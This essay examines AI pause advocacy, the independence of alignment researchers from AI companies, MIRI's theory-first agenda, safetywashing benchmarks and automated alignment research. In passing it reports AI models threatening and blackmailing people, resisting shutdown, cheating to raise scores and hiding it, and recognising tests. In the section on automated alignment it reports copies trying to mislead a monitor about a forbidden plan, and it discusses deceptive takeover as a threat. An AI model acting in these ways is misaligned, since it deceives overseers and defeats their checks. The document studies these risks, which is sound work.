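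The waiting period would still fall far short of what the argument from time requires. Lifland supports several of the proposals, including the power to block, and his group has modelled the waiting period, generously assuming that it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. In the median case, it delayed full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are one group's estimates, with wide uncertainty. In the same model, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waiting period causes delays of about two and four weeks, respectively.

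The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the details in Amodei's second essay, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have described the car as slowing only to 85.

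Even a fully enforceable limit can be too weak. MIRI and PauseAI both want the law to give alignment research enough time to succeed, and the field cannot build a years-long record of success during a delay of two to five months.

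## Independence from AI companies

Even a halt that lasted decades would not settle who does alignment research in the meantime. Many alignment researchers work for the companies that a halt would restrain, and others rely on those companies for money or for models to study. Some pause advocates distrust research that depends on the companies in these ways. A researcher can depend on a company in five ways: through a salary, grants, donors who own the company's shares, access to its models and computing power, and its control over what researchers publish.

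### Five kinds of dependence

A salary is the most direct tie, because an employer chooses what its researchers work on. According to *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post about AI companies, managers can order safety staff to do development work they never signed up for and fire those who refuse. Such orders are probably rarer than a gradual shift toward whatever helps the next product. Joe Rogero, who works on MIRI's communications team, described that shift in a 2025 essay advising software engineers not to work for frontier developers. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This helps developers control what a model does, but it was also a breakthrough in making chatbots people would pay for. A salaried researcher can report every result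 honestly and still spend years on problems that matter mainly to the product.

Grants give a company less control, since the researcher answers to a university or a nonprofit, but the company still chooses which proposals to fund. Suppose it receives ten equally good ones, and three of them might show that developers should stop training larger models. If it funds only the other seven, every resulting paper may be accurate, but nobody writes the three that could have hurt the company. Researchers who hope for a second grant learn what the funder likes and may stop proposing work it would dislike.

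Donors who own shares in an AI company gain when it succeeds, even if their money reaches researchers through a charity. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest donors to AI safety, were both early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn, who also invested in DeepMind, describes his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would probably have found ordinary venture capital without him. He finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund but generally does not vote on its grants. That keeps him out of individual decisions, although the people who make them know whose money it is. One critic compares such grantmakers to journalists who can guess what their superiors would dislike without anyone telling them. It is a reasonable suspicion, but the critic had no evidence about any particular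 grant. (Whether these donors also leave less money for campaigning against AI development is a separate worry.)

A developer can also influence people it doesn't pay, by controlling access to its models. Researchers need the company's permission to study an unreleased model, and they could lose access to the next one if they write a harsh report. The company also decides whether outsiders get a chat window, the model's written reasoning or the weights themselves, and some questions about what happens inside a model can't be answered without the weights. Researchers who need thousands of chips similarly depend on whoever supplies them.

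The best-known dispute over publication involved Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that Google forced her out after a long disagreement over a paper on the risks of large language models, a line of research central to Google's business. According to TIME, she had refused to take her name off the paper. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Within two weeks, more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition against her removal. The paper was published anyway, but her departure may have led other Google researchers to change their own papers without the public knowing. Contracts can also restrict researchers without a public dispute. Rogero warns that a researcher who makes an important alignment discovery inside a company may have no right to take it elsewhere.

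### Bias and legitimization

All five kinds of dependence can bias research by changing which questions people ask, how they answer them or which answers they publish. Legitimization is a different harm, in which a developer's safety work makes its continued AI development look acceptable. This can happen even when the work is excellent. Suppose a company publishes a method for catching deceptive models, and independent researchers confirm that it works. A legislator might reasonably take this as a sign that the company is careful, and lose interest in limiting what it trains.

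Leahy and Gabe, who want all progress toward human-level AI to stop, say this happened to them with responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. Many people in AI safety publicly endorsed these policies. Others then told the pair that they were in a minority, that there was an acceptable way to continue, and that nobody needed to stop. Leahy and Gabe add that Dario Amodei used his company's policy to portray a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

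Leahy and Gabe accuse the endorsers of lying, because many of them privately thought that a saner world would stop. One commenter objected that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. I think the commenter is right about the honesty, but the objection doesn't answer the complaint about legitimization, because an honest endorsement can help a company argue against a halt just as well as a dishonest one.

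Some remedies for bias make legitimization worse. Open data and outside replication reduce bias, but they also give people more reason to trust a company whose research passes these checks. Readers need to know that a company paid for a study in order to judge it, but this disclosure also improves the company's reputation when the research is good. Keeping the funding secret would deny the company that credit, but it would also prevent readers from looking for the company's influence.

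Legitimization is also hard to measure, and safety research sometimes makes a company look worse. For example, OpenAI's model Astra could often tell that researchers were testing it. This finding is an argument for a halt, and researchers needed OpenAI's cooperation to run the tests. The effect on a company's reputation therefore depends a good deal on what the research finds and whether the public hears about it.

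### The statement at PauseCon 2026

PauseAI US told volunteers at its April 2026 conference in Washington, "We cautiously support some technical safety work," and ruled out working with AI companies, according to Rogero's *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*.

The sentence expressing caution came from PauseAI US, but the two reasons for it carry less authority because they are a sympathetic outsider's reconstruction. A comment under Rogero's account, almost certainly his own, gives both reasons (disguised capabilities research and reliance on the companies), but introduces them with "as I understand it" and does not fully endorse them. In the same discussion, Rogero wrote that he could only make an informed guess about the leadership's thinking.

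The sentence is best read as what PauseAI US wanted to tell its volunteers in April 2026, not as adopted policy. PauseAI, the separate global organisation, published its 2026 plan in its *Legal Information*. The plan lists seven activities, including recruiting volunteers, organising protests and researching policy measures, but includes no position on alignment funding. One activity, distributing donations to projects that share PauseAI's goals, is broad enough to cover a research grant, but the only grants the document describes are small ones for volunteers who organise events or make content.

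Holly Elmore wrote on a fundraising page for PauseAI US that she sets its strategy. Her own views are much harsher than the talking point.

### Elmore's criticism of researchers who join developers

In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Elmore said that all technical safety work now takes place in the AI industry, done either by company employees or by outsiders who need a company's permission to look at its models. She called this "utterly unacceptable". Her claim is too strong for the whole field, since a university theorist can work without access to any company's models, but it is closer to the truth for research on the newest systems.

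Elmore's best-known target is Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent years at Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. In late 2025 Carlsmith announced that he was moving to Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. He also wrote that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a significant probability of "destroying the entire future of the human species". Elmore called him a "Sellout" and dismissed his post as "grade A cope", according to a journalist's account she reproduces in *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry” in FOOM Magazine*.

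She told Shapira more about her objections. Carlsmith had explained the reasons against joining Anthropic in great detail before he joined, and she thinks people wrongly praised him for this, as though admitting to a problem excused it. She also thinks his arrival reassured other employees. Carlsmith was popular among effective altruists, so people with doubts about working at Anthropic could tell themselves that he had considered the question carefully and still joined. If she is right, his presence helps legitimize the company to its own employees, however well he does his job.

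Elmore's evidence for the second, more interesting point is mostly her own impression of Anthropic's staff. She also suggests that Carlsmith found the job too exciting to turn down, a guess nobody else can check. Shapira, who agrees with her about pausing, says he pushes back on this habit of psychoanalysing people. The job didn't stop Carlsmith from publishing a frightening opinion of his new employer's work. He did show the post to communications staff at Open Philanthropy and Anthropic beforehand, though he says he was speaking only for himself.

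Elmore extends the criticism to people who fund or organise technical research from outside the companies. She told Ben Goldhaber, who had joined Coefficient Giving, that he should quit, arguing that such research is more likely to help capabilities than safety. She told Shapira that almost everyone who does technical safety research ends up in industry, where the good jobs are. If so, a grant to an independent researcher may partly pay to train a future company employee, and a researcher who hopes for such a job already has a reason to avoid offending the company.

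Shapira suggested that recruits demand conditions, such as the right to say on their public profiles that they work at Anthropic but that somebody should stop it. This would reduce the legitimacy they lend the company, because a visible dissenter makes it look less responsible, but it would do much less to address concerns about their salaries. Elmore replied that Anthropic had already dropped its own conditional safety commitments twice, so she saw little reason to rely on its promises.

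80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* instead calls these jobs an important option for people who want to reduce catastrophic risk, but warns that their impact is hard to assess. One reader of Rogero's essay on working for developers argued for joining them because, if the companies have a 20% chance of building an aligned superintelligence, a researcher who raises it to 20.01% has done something enormously valuable.

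Another reader answered that the same researcher might also speed the company up and leave outsiders less time. Suppose that outsiders, given enough time, have an 80% chance of solving alignment. The reader calculated that joining does net harm if it lowers the outsiders' chance by as little as 0.0025 percentage points. That figure is correct if success by either group would be enough and the two chances are independent:

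- At the start, the chance that both groups fail is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.
- When the company's chance rises by 0.01 points, this falls to 0.7999 × 0.2 = 0.15998.
- When the outsiders' chance then drops by 0.0025 points, it returns to 0.7999 × 0.200025, or almost exactly 0.16.

In this example, a small drop in the outsiders' chance of success cancels a gain four times as large because the company will probably fail and everyone is relying on the outsiders. But their 80% chance was an assumption. If it were 5%, it would have to fall by about 0.012 points to cancel the same gain, and joining would look better. The outsiders' chance depends mainly on how much time they get, so the case against joining a developer is stronger if people expect a long halt than if they expect a race.

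The first reader thought the real disagreement was about method. In this reader's view, the companies are a natural place to do alignment research if successful alignment will look like ordinary work on training neural networks, but a poor place if it needs theory that nobody yet has. The reader's opponent suspected that people find it easier to believe alignment will look like ordinary training work when that belief allows them to accept a well-paid job. The reader replied that someone could say the same about comfortable jobs doing theory at nonprofits.

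A reader asked how anyone would build an aligned system if the companies employed no alignment researchers. Rogero replied that if outsiders produced a flawless manual, the companies' ordinary engineers could probably follow it. That seems right for a flawless manual, but until alignment is solved, the available methods will all be rough ones that work in some cases and fail in others, so the companies would need employees who understand where they fail.

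Rogero is also less strict than Elmore about what counts as independence. He is glad that developers have published some alignment research, and he recommends that engineers consider METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which study AI systems from outside the big developers. He objects mainly to employment by a company trying to build superhuman AI, whereas Elmore also objects to needing such a company's permission.

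### OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project

OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project is harder to judge than a job at OpenAI, because the money comes from a frontier developer but a government body decides who gets it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) for the fund, which UK AISI created for independent research. This is roughly a fifth of the £27 million total, and the rest comes from other public, philanthropic and industry backers.

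UK AISI, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, selects the projects, and Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer OpenAI's grant. OpenAI says its contribution neither created a new selection process nor influences the existing one. UK AISI already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals when OpenAI announced the grant, and the money lets it fund more of them. Projects usually receive between £50,000 and £1 million, so the grant could support between five of the largest projects and 112 of the smallest.

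The timing is a real safeguard, because applicants who had already submitted their proposals could not tailor them to a donor who arrived later, and OpenAI could not suggest topics to them. The topics, which include computational complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, also have little to do with selling chatbots. OpenAI may risk little by funding complexity theorists, since they are unlikely to publish findings that reflect badly on ChatGPT, but UK AISI chose this mix of topics, and pause advocates who prefer theory would have trouble objecting to it.

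The assurance about influence comes from OpenAI itself, and the contract would be better evidence. OpenAI does not say whether it sees proposals, receives results early, or has promised to contribute again. The last question matters most because, even if OpenAI's account is accurate and it cannot steer the current round, UK AISI would know before a later round that it could lose about a fifth of the fund by offending OpenAI. UK AISI has a second reason to stay on good terms with developers, since it needs their cooperation to test their models before release. Both pressures exist even if nobody at OpenAI asks for anything. An experienced public funder may well resist them, and OpenAI could remove most of the first by promising several years' money with no right to withdraw it.

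A grantee might still depend on industry for computing power. The fund offers projects optional access to it, and one of the fund's backers is the cloud business of Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic. This access hardly matters to a mathematician, but it could matter more than the grant to someone who needs to run many experiments on large models.

The grant therefore seems fairly free of bias for the current round. Legitimization is harder to avoid, as the announcement shows. In it, OpenAI says that it invests heavily in safety, defends releasing gradually more capable models as a way to find problems early, and argues that responsible development needs safety work closely tied to building and releasing models. Halt advocates reject that approach, but the independent researchers' good reputation now helps OpenAI present it, and would do so even if they did superb work and never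 spoke to anyone at OpenAI.

A government could avoid much of this by funding the research with a compulsory levy on developers. The money would come from the same companies, but none of them could threaten to withdraw it or take credit for donating it. However, a government that earns money from AI development has one more reason to let it continue.

### Independence terms in actual grants

Some organisations already have funding rules meant to protect their independence. Technology companies, charities and academic institutions set up Partnership on AI, whose original supporters included Apple, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, Partnership on AI treats its main corporate funding as general support to prevent undue influence over its agenda, so a company cannot earmark a contribution for a particular programme or receive services in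 return. This rule stops a company from funding only the studies that suit it, but the company can still withdraw its funding altogether. Partnership on AI does not campaign for a pause, so its rules are an example of what is practical rather than evidence of what pause advocates require.

PauseAI UK has stricter rules for money it receives. It asks anyone giving more than £10,000 where the money comes from, whether they are acting for someone else and whether they have major financial interests in AI. An investor might, for instance, want the group to attack one company and leave its competitor alone. The board approves donations, and the group returns the gift if a donor with a large stake in AI tries to influence strategy. It applies much the same rules to major donor advisers. But donors can stay anonymous to the public, so outsiders have to trust the board, which includes PauseAI's founder,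 Joep Meindertsma.

PauseAI UK would also accept money from AI company employees, so the pause movement is not united in refusing any connection with company money. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, thinks it isn't obvious that safety work at Anthropic makes the problem worse, which is close to the opposite of Elmore's view. Elmore describes PauseAI US as independent of both the AI companies and Open Philanthropy.

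These rules apply to accepting donations, whereas a condition on alignment funding would have to bind the researchers who receive grants. The Future of Life Institute supports a pause and gives money away, so it is the obvious place to look for such a condition. It is unclear whether the institute requires the researchers it funds to be independent of AI companies, and its politics are not enough evidence that it does. Tallinn, one of its founders, has said that the institute's approach to investing in AI resembles his own.

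A funder could write such terms without much difficulty. It could leave all decisions about publication to the researcher, pay for several years in advance and have people with no stake in AI companies choose the projects. It could also ask applicants to disclose any shares in developers and any job offers from them. These terms would not stop a grantee from joining Anthropic two years later, the pattern Elmore complains about. A ban on later employment might, but many good applicants would probably refuse to sign it, and it would punish people for leaving a field that offers few permanent jobs.

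### Whether outsiders study the wrong systems

The main drawback of strict independence is that outsiders may study the wrong systems. The most worrying behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, and the companies that train those models decide who can examine them. A researcher who refuses all help from developers might spend years explaining an old model and learn little about the next one. OpenAI makes a similar argument, saying that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a great deal of computing power.

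Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes the researcher David Krueger, who says many of his colleagues believe they have to work in industry to study the latest models. Some, he says, feel their work is less relevant without access to those models. But access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

Advocates of independence can take part of their answer from OpenAI's own announcement. OpenAI accepts that developers have no comparative advantage in many useful kinds of research, and that fundamental breakthroughs may change which approaches matter. It wants outsiders to pursue ideas that would still be useful if today's dominant methods failed. This is a good reply for conceptual and mathematical work, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether a particular new model is hiding its intentions.

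For that kind of question, Elmore repeated to Shapira her view that outside regulation has to come first. The argument has some force, because a regulator with the legal power to inspect models could give researchers access even if the company objected to them. Until such a law exists, though, researchers who follow her advice give up the chance to examine the newest systems, and others who are less worried about the companies will examine them instead.

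The outside evaluators whom several companies promised to admit in September 2026 would fall between these positions. They would have almost as much access as employees but none of their duties, which makes them more independent than Carlsmith. But the companies are admitting them voluntarily and could presumably stop. Their independence would be much harder to take away if they had a legal right to enter and to publish what they found without the company's approval. In the meantime, researchers who don't want to depend on a developer's permission can work on theory or on models whose weights are already public.

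## Theory and the study of existing models over work that needs larger models

Theory and public models suit researchers who distrust AI companies, but MIRI had preferred theory for years for other reasons. It thought nobody understood the alignment problem well enough even to state it precisely, and it did not expect work on the AI systems of the time to change that.

### Deconfusion and agent foundations

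In a 2018 account of its research, MIRI called its aim "deconfusion", meaning work that lets people think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Nate Soares, who wrote part of the account, gives the example of infinity. A ten-year-old who hears that eight plus infinity is still infinity may subtract infinity from both sides and find that eight equals zero. The best mathematicians of 1700 were almost as confused. Georg Cantor and others later worked out how to reason about infinite quantities, so a student today can avoid the mistake without being nearly as clever as Cantor.

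Agent foundations, the subject of MIRI's first published research agenda (2014), is meant to do the same for reasoning machines. The usual mathematics of rational choice describes a reasoner outside the problem, like a chess player looking at a board. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about and much smaller than that world. It may also have to reason about itself, and may contain parts that work against each other. MIRI wanted a mathematical description that fits such a system.

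Logical induction is a good example of what the programme produced. Ordinary probability theory works less well for uncertainty about mathematics than for uncertainty about the weather. A sensible person would give a one in ten chance that some distant, uncalculated digit of pi is a 7. But the digit follows from the definition of pi, and ordinary probability theory requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows from what it already knows. The probability must therefore be 0 or 1, and someone who hasn't done the calculation can't tell which. Soares writes that MIRI could not at first write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle.

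In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a theory that treats probabilities as prices in a market. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner adjusts the prices as slow calculation settles more statements. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited loss.

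Suppose the reasoner prices each claim of the form "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader who sells a share in every such claim collects 50 cents each time and pays out a dollar about one time in ten, making an average profit of 40 cents. The trader could do this forever, so a reasoner who kept to those prices would fail the test. If the price fell to 2 cents, another trader could profit by buying. The price has to settle near 10 cents, unless some fast strategy can find a pattern in the digits. So for a reasoner who has not calculated the digit, the definition gives the sensible probability that it is a 7, one in ten.

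The known algorithm for doing this is far too slow to use, and MIRI never expected engineers to use it. Soares cared less about the theorem than about being "a little less confused." The work matters for alignment because an AI also has to be uncertain about things that follow from what it knows, such as what a piece of code will do when it runs. It is still a long way from producing an aligned system. Yudkowsky compares it to inventing calculus and Newtonian mechanics before trying to land a rocket on the Moon.

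### Why MIRI did not try to make current systems more robust

Many safety researchers try to make current systems harder to trick and less likely to fail in unfamiliar situations. MIRI thought that even major progress on this would not help much with smarter-than-human AI, because a system built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align.

Its main argument is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced brains that pursue things that used to correlate with doing so, which is why humans now enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Training might similarly produce an AI that pursues something that only correlated with its developers' goal in training. More tests in situations like those in training wouldn't reveal the difference, since both goals lead to the same behaviour there.

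MIRI's later essay *The Problem* adds that developers cannot rehearse the situation they most need to know about, in which an AI has a real chance of taking over. Similarly, an employer cannot learn whether a candidate would abuse power by watching the candidate hold power in a board game. Even a fairly unintelligent AI could work out that it should behave well until it has a real chance to take over.

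Robustness is still worth having, regardless of what it shows about superintelligence, because a chatbot that resists manipulation is less useful to criminals. MIRI's argument is about what alignment funding should pay for, and it assumes that the dangerous systems will differ from today's in important ways.

The programme MIRI described in 2018 also included experiments, such as writing software to test researchers' intuitions. One of its aims was to find a method, transparent from the start, that could replace gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in many small steps.

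### Studying the models that already exist

Yudkowsky and Soares's more recent position also allows plenty of experiments. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, they "strongly recommend against this entire AI paradigm". They consider the current approach a dead end for alignment, however well it works for capabilities, but think researchers should study the models it has already produced.

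Yudkowsky and Soares tell AI companies, "You can stop pushing," since they think there is now enough information "to occupy researchers for decades". They have specific behaviors in mind. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, threatened its users. Other models have flattered people excessively, or cheated and tried to hide it. In controlled tests, models have blackmailed people and resisted shutdown. Nobody knows exactly why, because nobody can follow what happened inside the models.

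In 2015, people who wanted to start AI companies told some pause and halt advocates that nobody could solve alignment without advanced AI to study. The advocates disagreed then, and they think the argument is much weaker now that there is so much to study. A company founded for this reason already has the AI it wanted to study.

Yudkowsky and Soares would permit theory and many experiments on existing models, but not work that advances the frontier. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would similarly forbid research that advances toward superintelligence but leave current AI in use. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times the draft's ceiling. Under the treaty, nobody could train another model on that scale, but people could continue to study the existing one.

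The promise of decades of useful work is in some tension with MIRI's belief that the hardest problems appear only in much more advanced systems. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that explaining Sydney would also teach people how intelligence works in general, and that a good theory might extend those lessons to systems nobody has built. But MIRI says that humanity is nowhere near such a theory, and that people could only properly test one on a superintelligence that had a real opportunity to take over. This is a serious gap in the plan, although MIRI expects that training larger models to fill it would be fatal.

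The category of "existing models" also grows. Whenever a company releases a larger model, researchers who had nothing to do with training it can study it and say they are using only existing models. Under a halt this would not matter, because no larger models would be added. Without a halt, a funder who did not want to reward each new release would need to set a cut-off date.

### Methods that spread to new models

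Research on old or small models can still speed up AI development, because a method that works on them often works on larger ones. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers.

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games. Five years later, the method helped turn a language model into ChatGPT. The original work did not need models close in size to the largest of its day, so a rule against research on larger models would have allowed it.

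Christiano defended this research in a 2023 post. He thought it was hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before anyone had put the basic solutions into practice, because researchers learn about the difficult problems by seeing where simple methods fail. He also thought the commercial effect was fairly small, since companies could have got much of the same benefit by training models to imitate good answers. He argued that if safety researchers had held back, people would have underestimated models' abilities for longer, and progress might later have been more sudden.

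His point about substitutes is plausible, because companies had strong reasons to make their models easier to use. But it reduces the credit the method deserves for safety. If companies would soon have found something nearly as good, the early research mainly provided experience. That experience is more valuable to someone who expects future alignment methods to grow out of today's than to someone who expects them to be completely different.

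MIRI is in the second group. *The Problem* objects that rewarding answers people rate highly already encourages flattery, and that this method breaks down once people cannot understand what they are rating. It compares the result to a tiger that has learned that eating its trainer has bad consequences but does not care whether the trainer survives.

Christiano's kind of work now dominates the field. Arb Research, which surveys technical AI safety every year, estimated in 2025 that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff were adjusting models' behaviour by training on their outputs, with funding from most of the industry. The estimate is rough because the team spent only about two hours on each entry in its survey. One group it lists, AE Studio, looks for methods that improve both alignment and capabilities. It presumably expects companies in a race to adopt a safety method more readily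 if the method also improves their product. That is an advantage if the race will continue anyway, but anyone trying to slow the race would see it as a reason not to fund the work.

Interpretability is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares ask for, since it might explain why Sydney threatened people. MIRI acknowledges some real progress but quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, as saying in 2024 that it was "absolutely ridiculous" to conclude from such progress that researchers had the problem under control. MIRI also warns that models have no separate "badness" component to find and remove, and that the persistence that makes an AI good at its job could also make it dangerous.

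If developers reject every version of a model in which interpretability tools detect dangerous thoughts, they may end up with a model whose dangerous thoughts the tools can't detect. A funder could therefore support using the tools to study finished models but not to train new ones. This distinction would be easy to write into a grant, but a company could still read the results and use the tools however it liked.

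### Benchmarks that reward larger models

The choice of benchmark can also push researchers toward larger models. If a safety score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, the simplest way to improve the score is to train a bigger model. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how often safety scores rise with capability.

They took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled the columns so that all had the same average and spread. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then gave them the weighting of the tests, PC1, along which the models differed most. A model's capability score is its weighted total:

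Capability score of model i = (B · PC1)_i

This number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. The researchers ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means an identical order, and they treated anything under 40% as low. For comparison, capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

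Two popular measures of alignment did badly. In MT-Bench, an AI grades a model's answers to 80 multi-part questions, and in Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

| Alignment benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

Both tests measure which answers people like, and people like clever answers, so the high correlations are not very surprising. MIRI would not call either one a test of alignment as it uses the word. The study shows that a company can report "alignment" progress after simply training a larger model, not that improving safety makes a model more capable. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test of random behaviour would have one too.

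Later studies are more encouraging. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites a finding that honesty, as measured by the MASK benchmark, does not correlate with general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.08 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. However, eleven of the 22 models tested for jailbreak resistance refused every harmful request, so the test provides little information about what separates the models.

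The same study adjusted for capability and found that differences between developers accounted for about a third of the variation on one safety measure and more than half on the other. This supports the case for safety research without larger models, because it suggests that developers' choices can make a model of a given capability noticeably safer. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and funders could make this a condition of a grant.

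### Automated alignment research

Automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the research, is the hardest approach to reconcile with the preference against larger models, because more capable models do the research better. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to pursue a version of the idea, then disbanded it ten months later. Yudkowsky and Soares think Anthropic now relies on it too, and they give two objections to it in the supplement section *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*.

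Pause and halt advocates object to using AI to solve alignment. They argue that the AI would have to understand a great deal about how intelligence works, which human scientists have made little progress on in seventy years. An AI that understood this much, they say, would also be capable of strategy and deception, so developers would need to have aligned it already.

The other is about the people checking the AI's work. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could tell a correct solution from a mistake or a trap. Developers could reject every proposal in which they found a flaw, but the AI might eventually produce one so complicated that they missed its flaws.

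In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, reported a success that bears on both objections. The study covered ten known failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and obeying jailbreaks. Five copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results and submitted its code to a monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, that checked for cheating. The copy then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored the result. The copies shared what they had learned and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

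The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. A method that raised a model from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the fractions from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the appropriate root. A method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero, so the copies couldn't win by doing very well on just one.

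The best methods reduced all ten failures, and they also worked on benchmarks the copies had never seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The size of the improvement varied a lot. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the copies closed 85% of the gap for deception, whereas two comparison runs on flattery closed 23% and 29%. The methods may also have made the models slightly worse at other tasks. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, though never by more than the margin of error, and the capability check could miss a drop of about ten points.

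Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours. The automated researchers beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The difference in cost may matter more to a funder. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour.

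#### What the result says about MIRI's objections

The study avoids the problem of human judgement by using failures that benchmarks can measure. This is a sensible way to begin, but the result provides little evidence about problems that have no benchmark, such as whether a superintelligence would seize power if it could. Chen and colleagues say the result may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

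*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives four reasons why people might miss more errors in AI-generated alignment research than in human work:

- Training and selection remove the mistakes that reviewers can see, so the remaining ones are mostly those they can't.
- AI systems make mistakes that do not resemble human ones.
- Their arguments may be too difficult for people to evaluate.
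- Copies of a model share weights and training, so many of them may make the same mistake and appear to confirm one another.

Checking automated alignment research is already difficult with today's systems. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the research organisation Arcadia Impact in which a run could produce a couple of hundred jargon-filled batches of proposed code changes. Researchers who looked through the logs often misunderstood what had happened. Some models cheated openly to raise their scores, and others raised their scores without understanding the point of the task.

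Monitors in the Anthropic study also caught cheating, flagging 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). Most cases were fairly harmless, with copies resubmitting a model in the hope of getting a higher score by luck, but eight involved an attempt to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. That is reassuring about these particular safeguards, though Chen and colleagues admit that their systems were not trying very hard to avoid detection. MIRI expects more capable systems to try much harder and be much better at it.

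The study should still make MIRI slightly more optimistic. Scher and colleagues count developers' failure to prevent jailbreaks, cheating and lying as evidence that those developers will fail to align a superintelligence. If failure on these easier problems is evidence against success on the harder one, progress on them has to be some evidence for success, though it may be weak because the improvements were partial and the main target models were tiny.

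*Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes building on results like these by first automating experimental work, where developers can check the results, and using it to find better ways of checking everything else. In an earlier study, Anthropic took a step in this direction by having automated researchers work on how a weaker AI could supervise a stronger one. Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research was shifting from having ideas to designing good tests of them. MIRI would probably agree about the bottleneck but doubt that people can remove it in time.

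MIRI's doubt about judging solutions from AI extends to solutions from humans. *The Problem* predicts that a well-funded crash programme staffed by humans would fail to identify methods that work, because too few people can recognise a good proposal and everyone else has reasons to exaggerate the promise of their own. If that is right, it counts against large grants for almost any kind of alignment research. Human research still avoids the risk that the researcher is a misaligned superintelligence, and a long halt would also allow time for slow criticism.

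#### Which side of the line it falls on

A limit on training computation would hardly affect this research. Half an hour on one of the chips used in the study is about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. If all 1,601 methods had used the full half hour, the total would have been roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, below the level at which MIRI's draft treaty requires approval for a single training run. This total excludes the computation Claude used to devise the methods, which counts as running a model rather than training one. Only the treaty's rules about research could restrict this kind of work.

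Such rules would need to account for what else the same system could do. A company could ask Claude to raise a programming or mathematics score instead of a safety score. Chen and colleagues, who are automating AI research themselves, concede that alignment may progress more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. This gives some support to Rogero's objection that automating AI research mostly helps capabilities.

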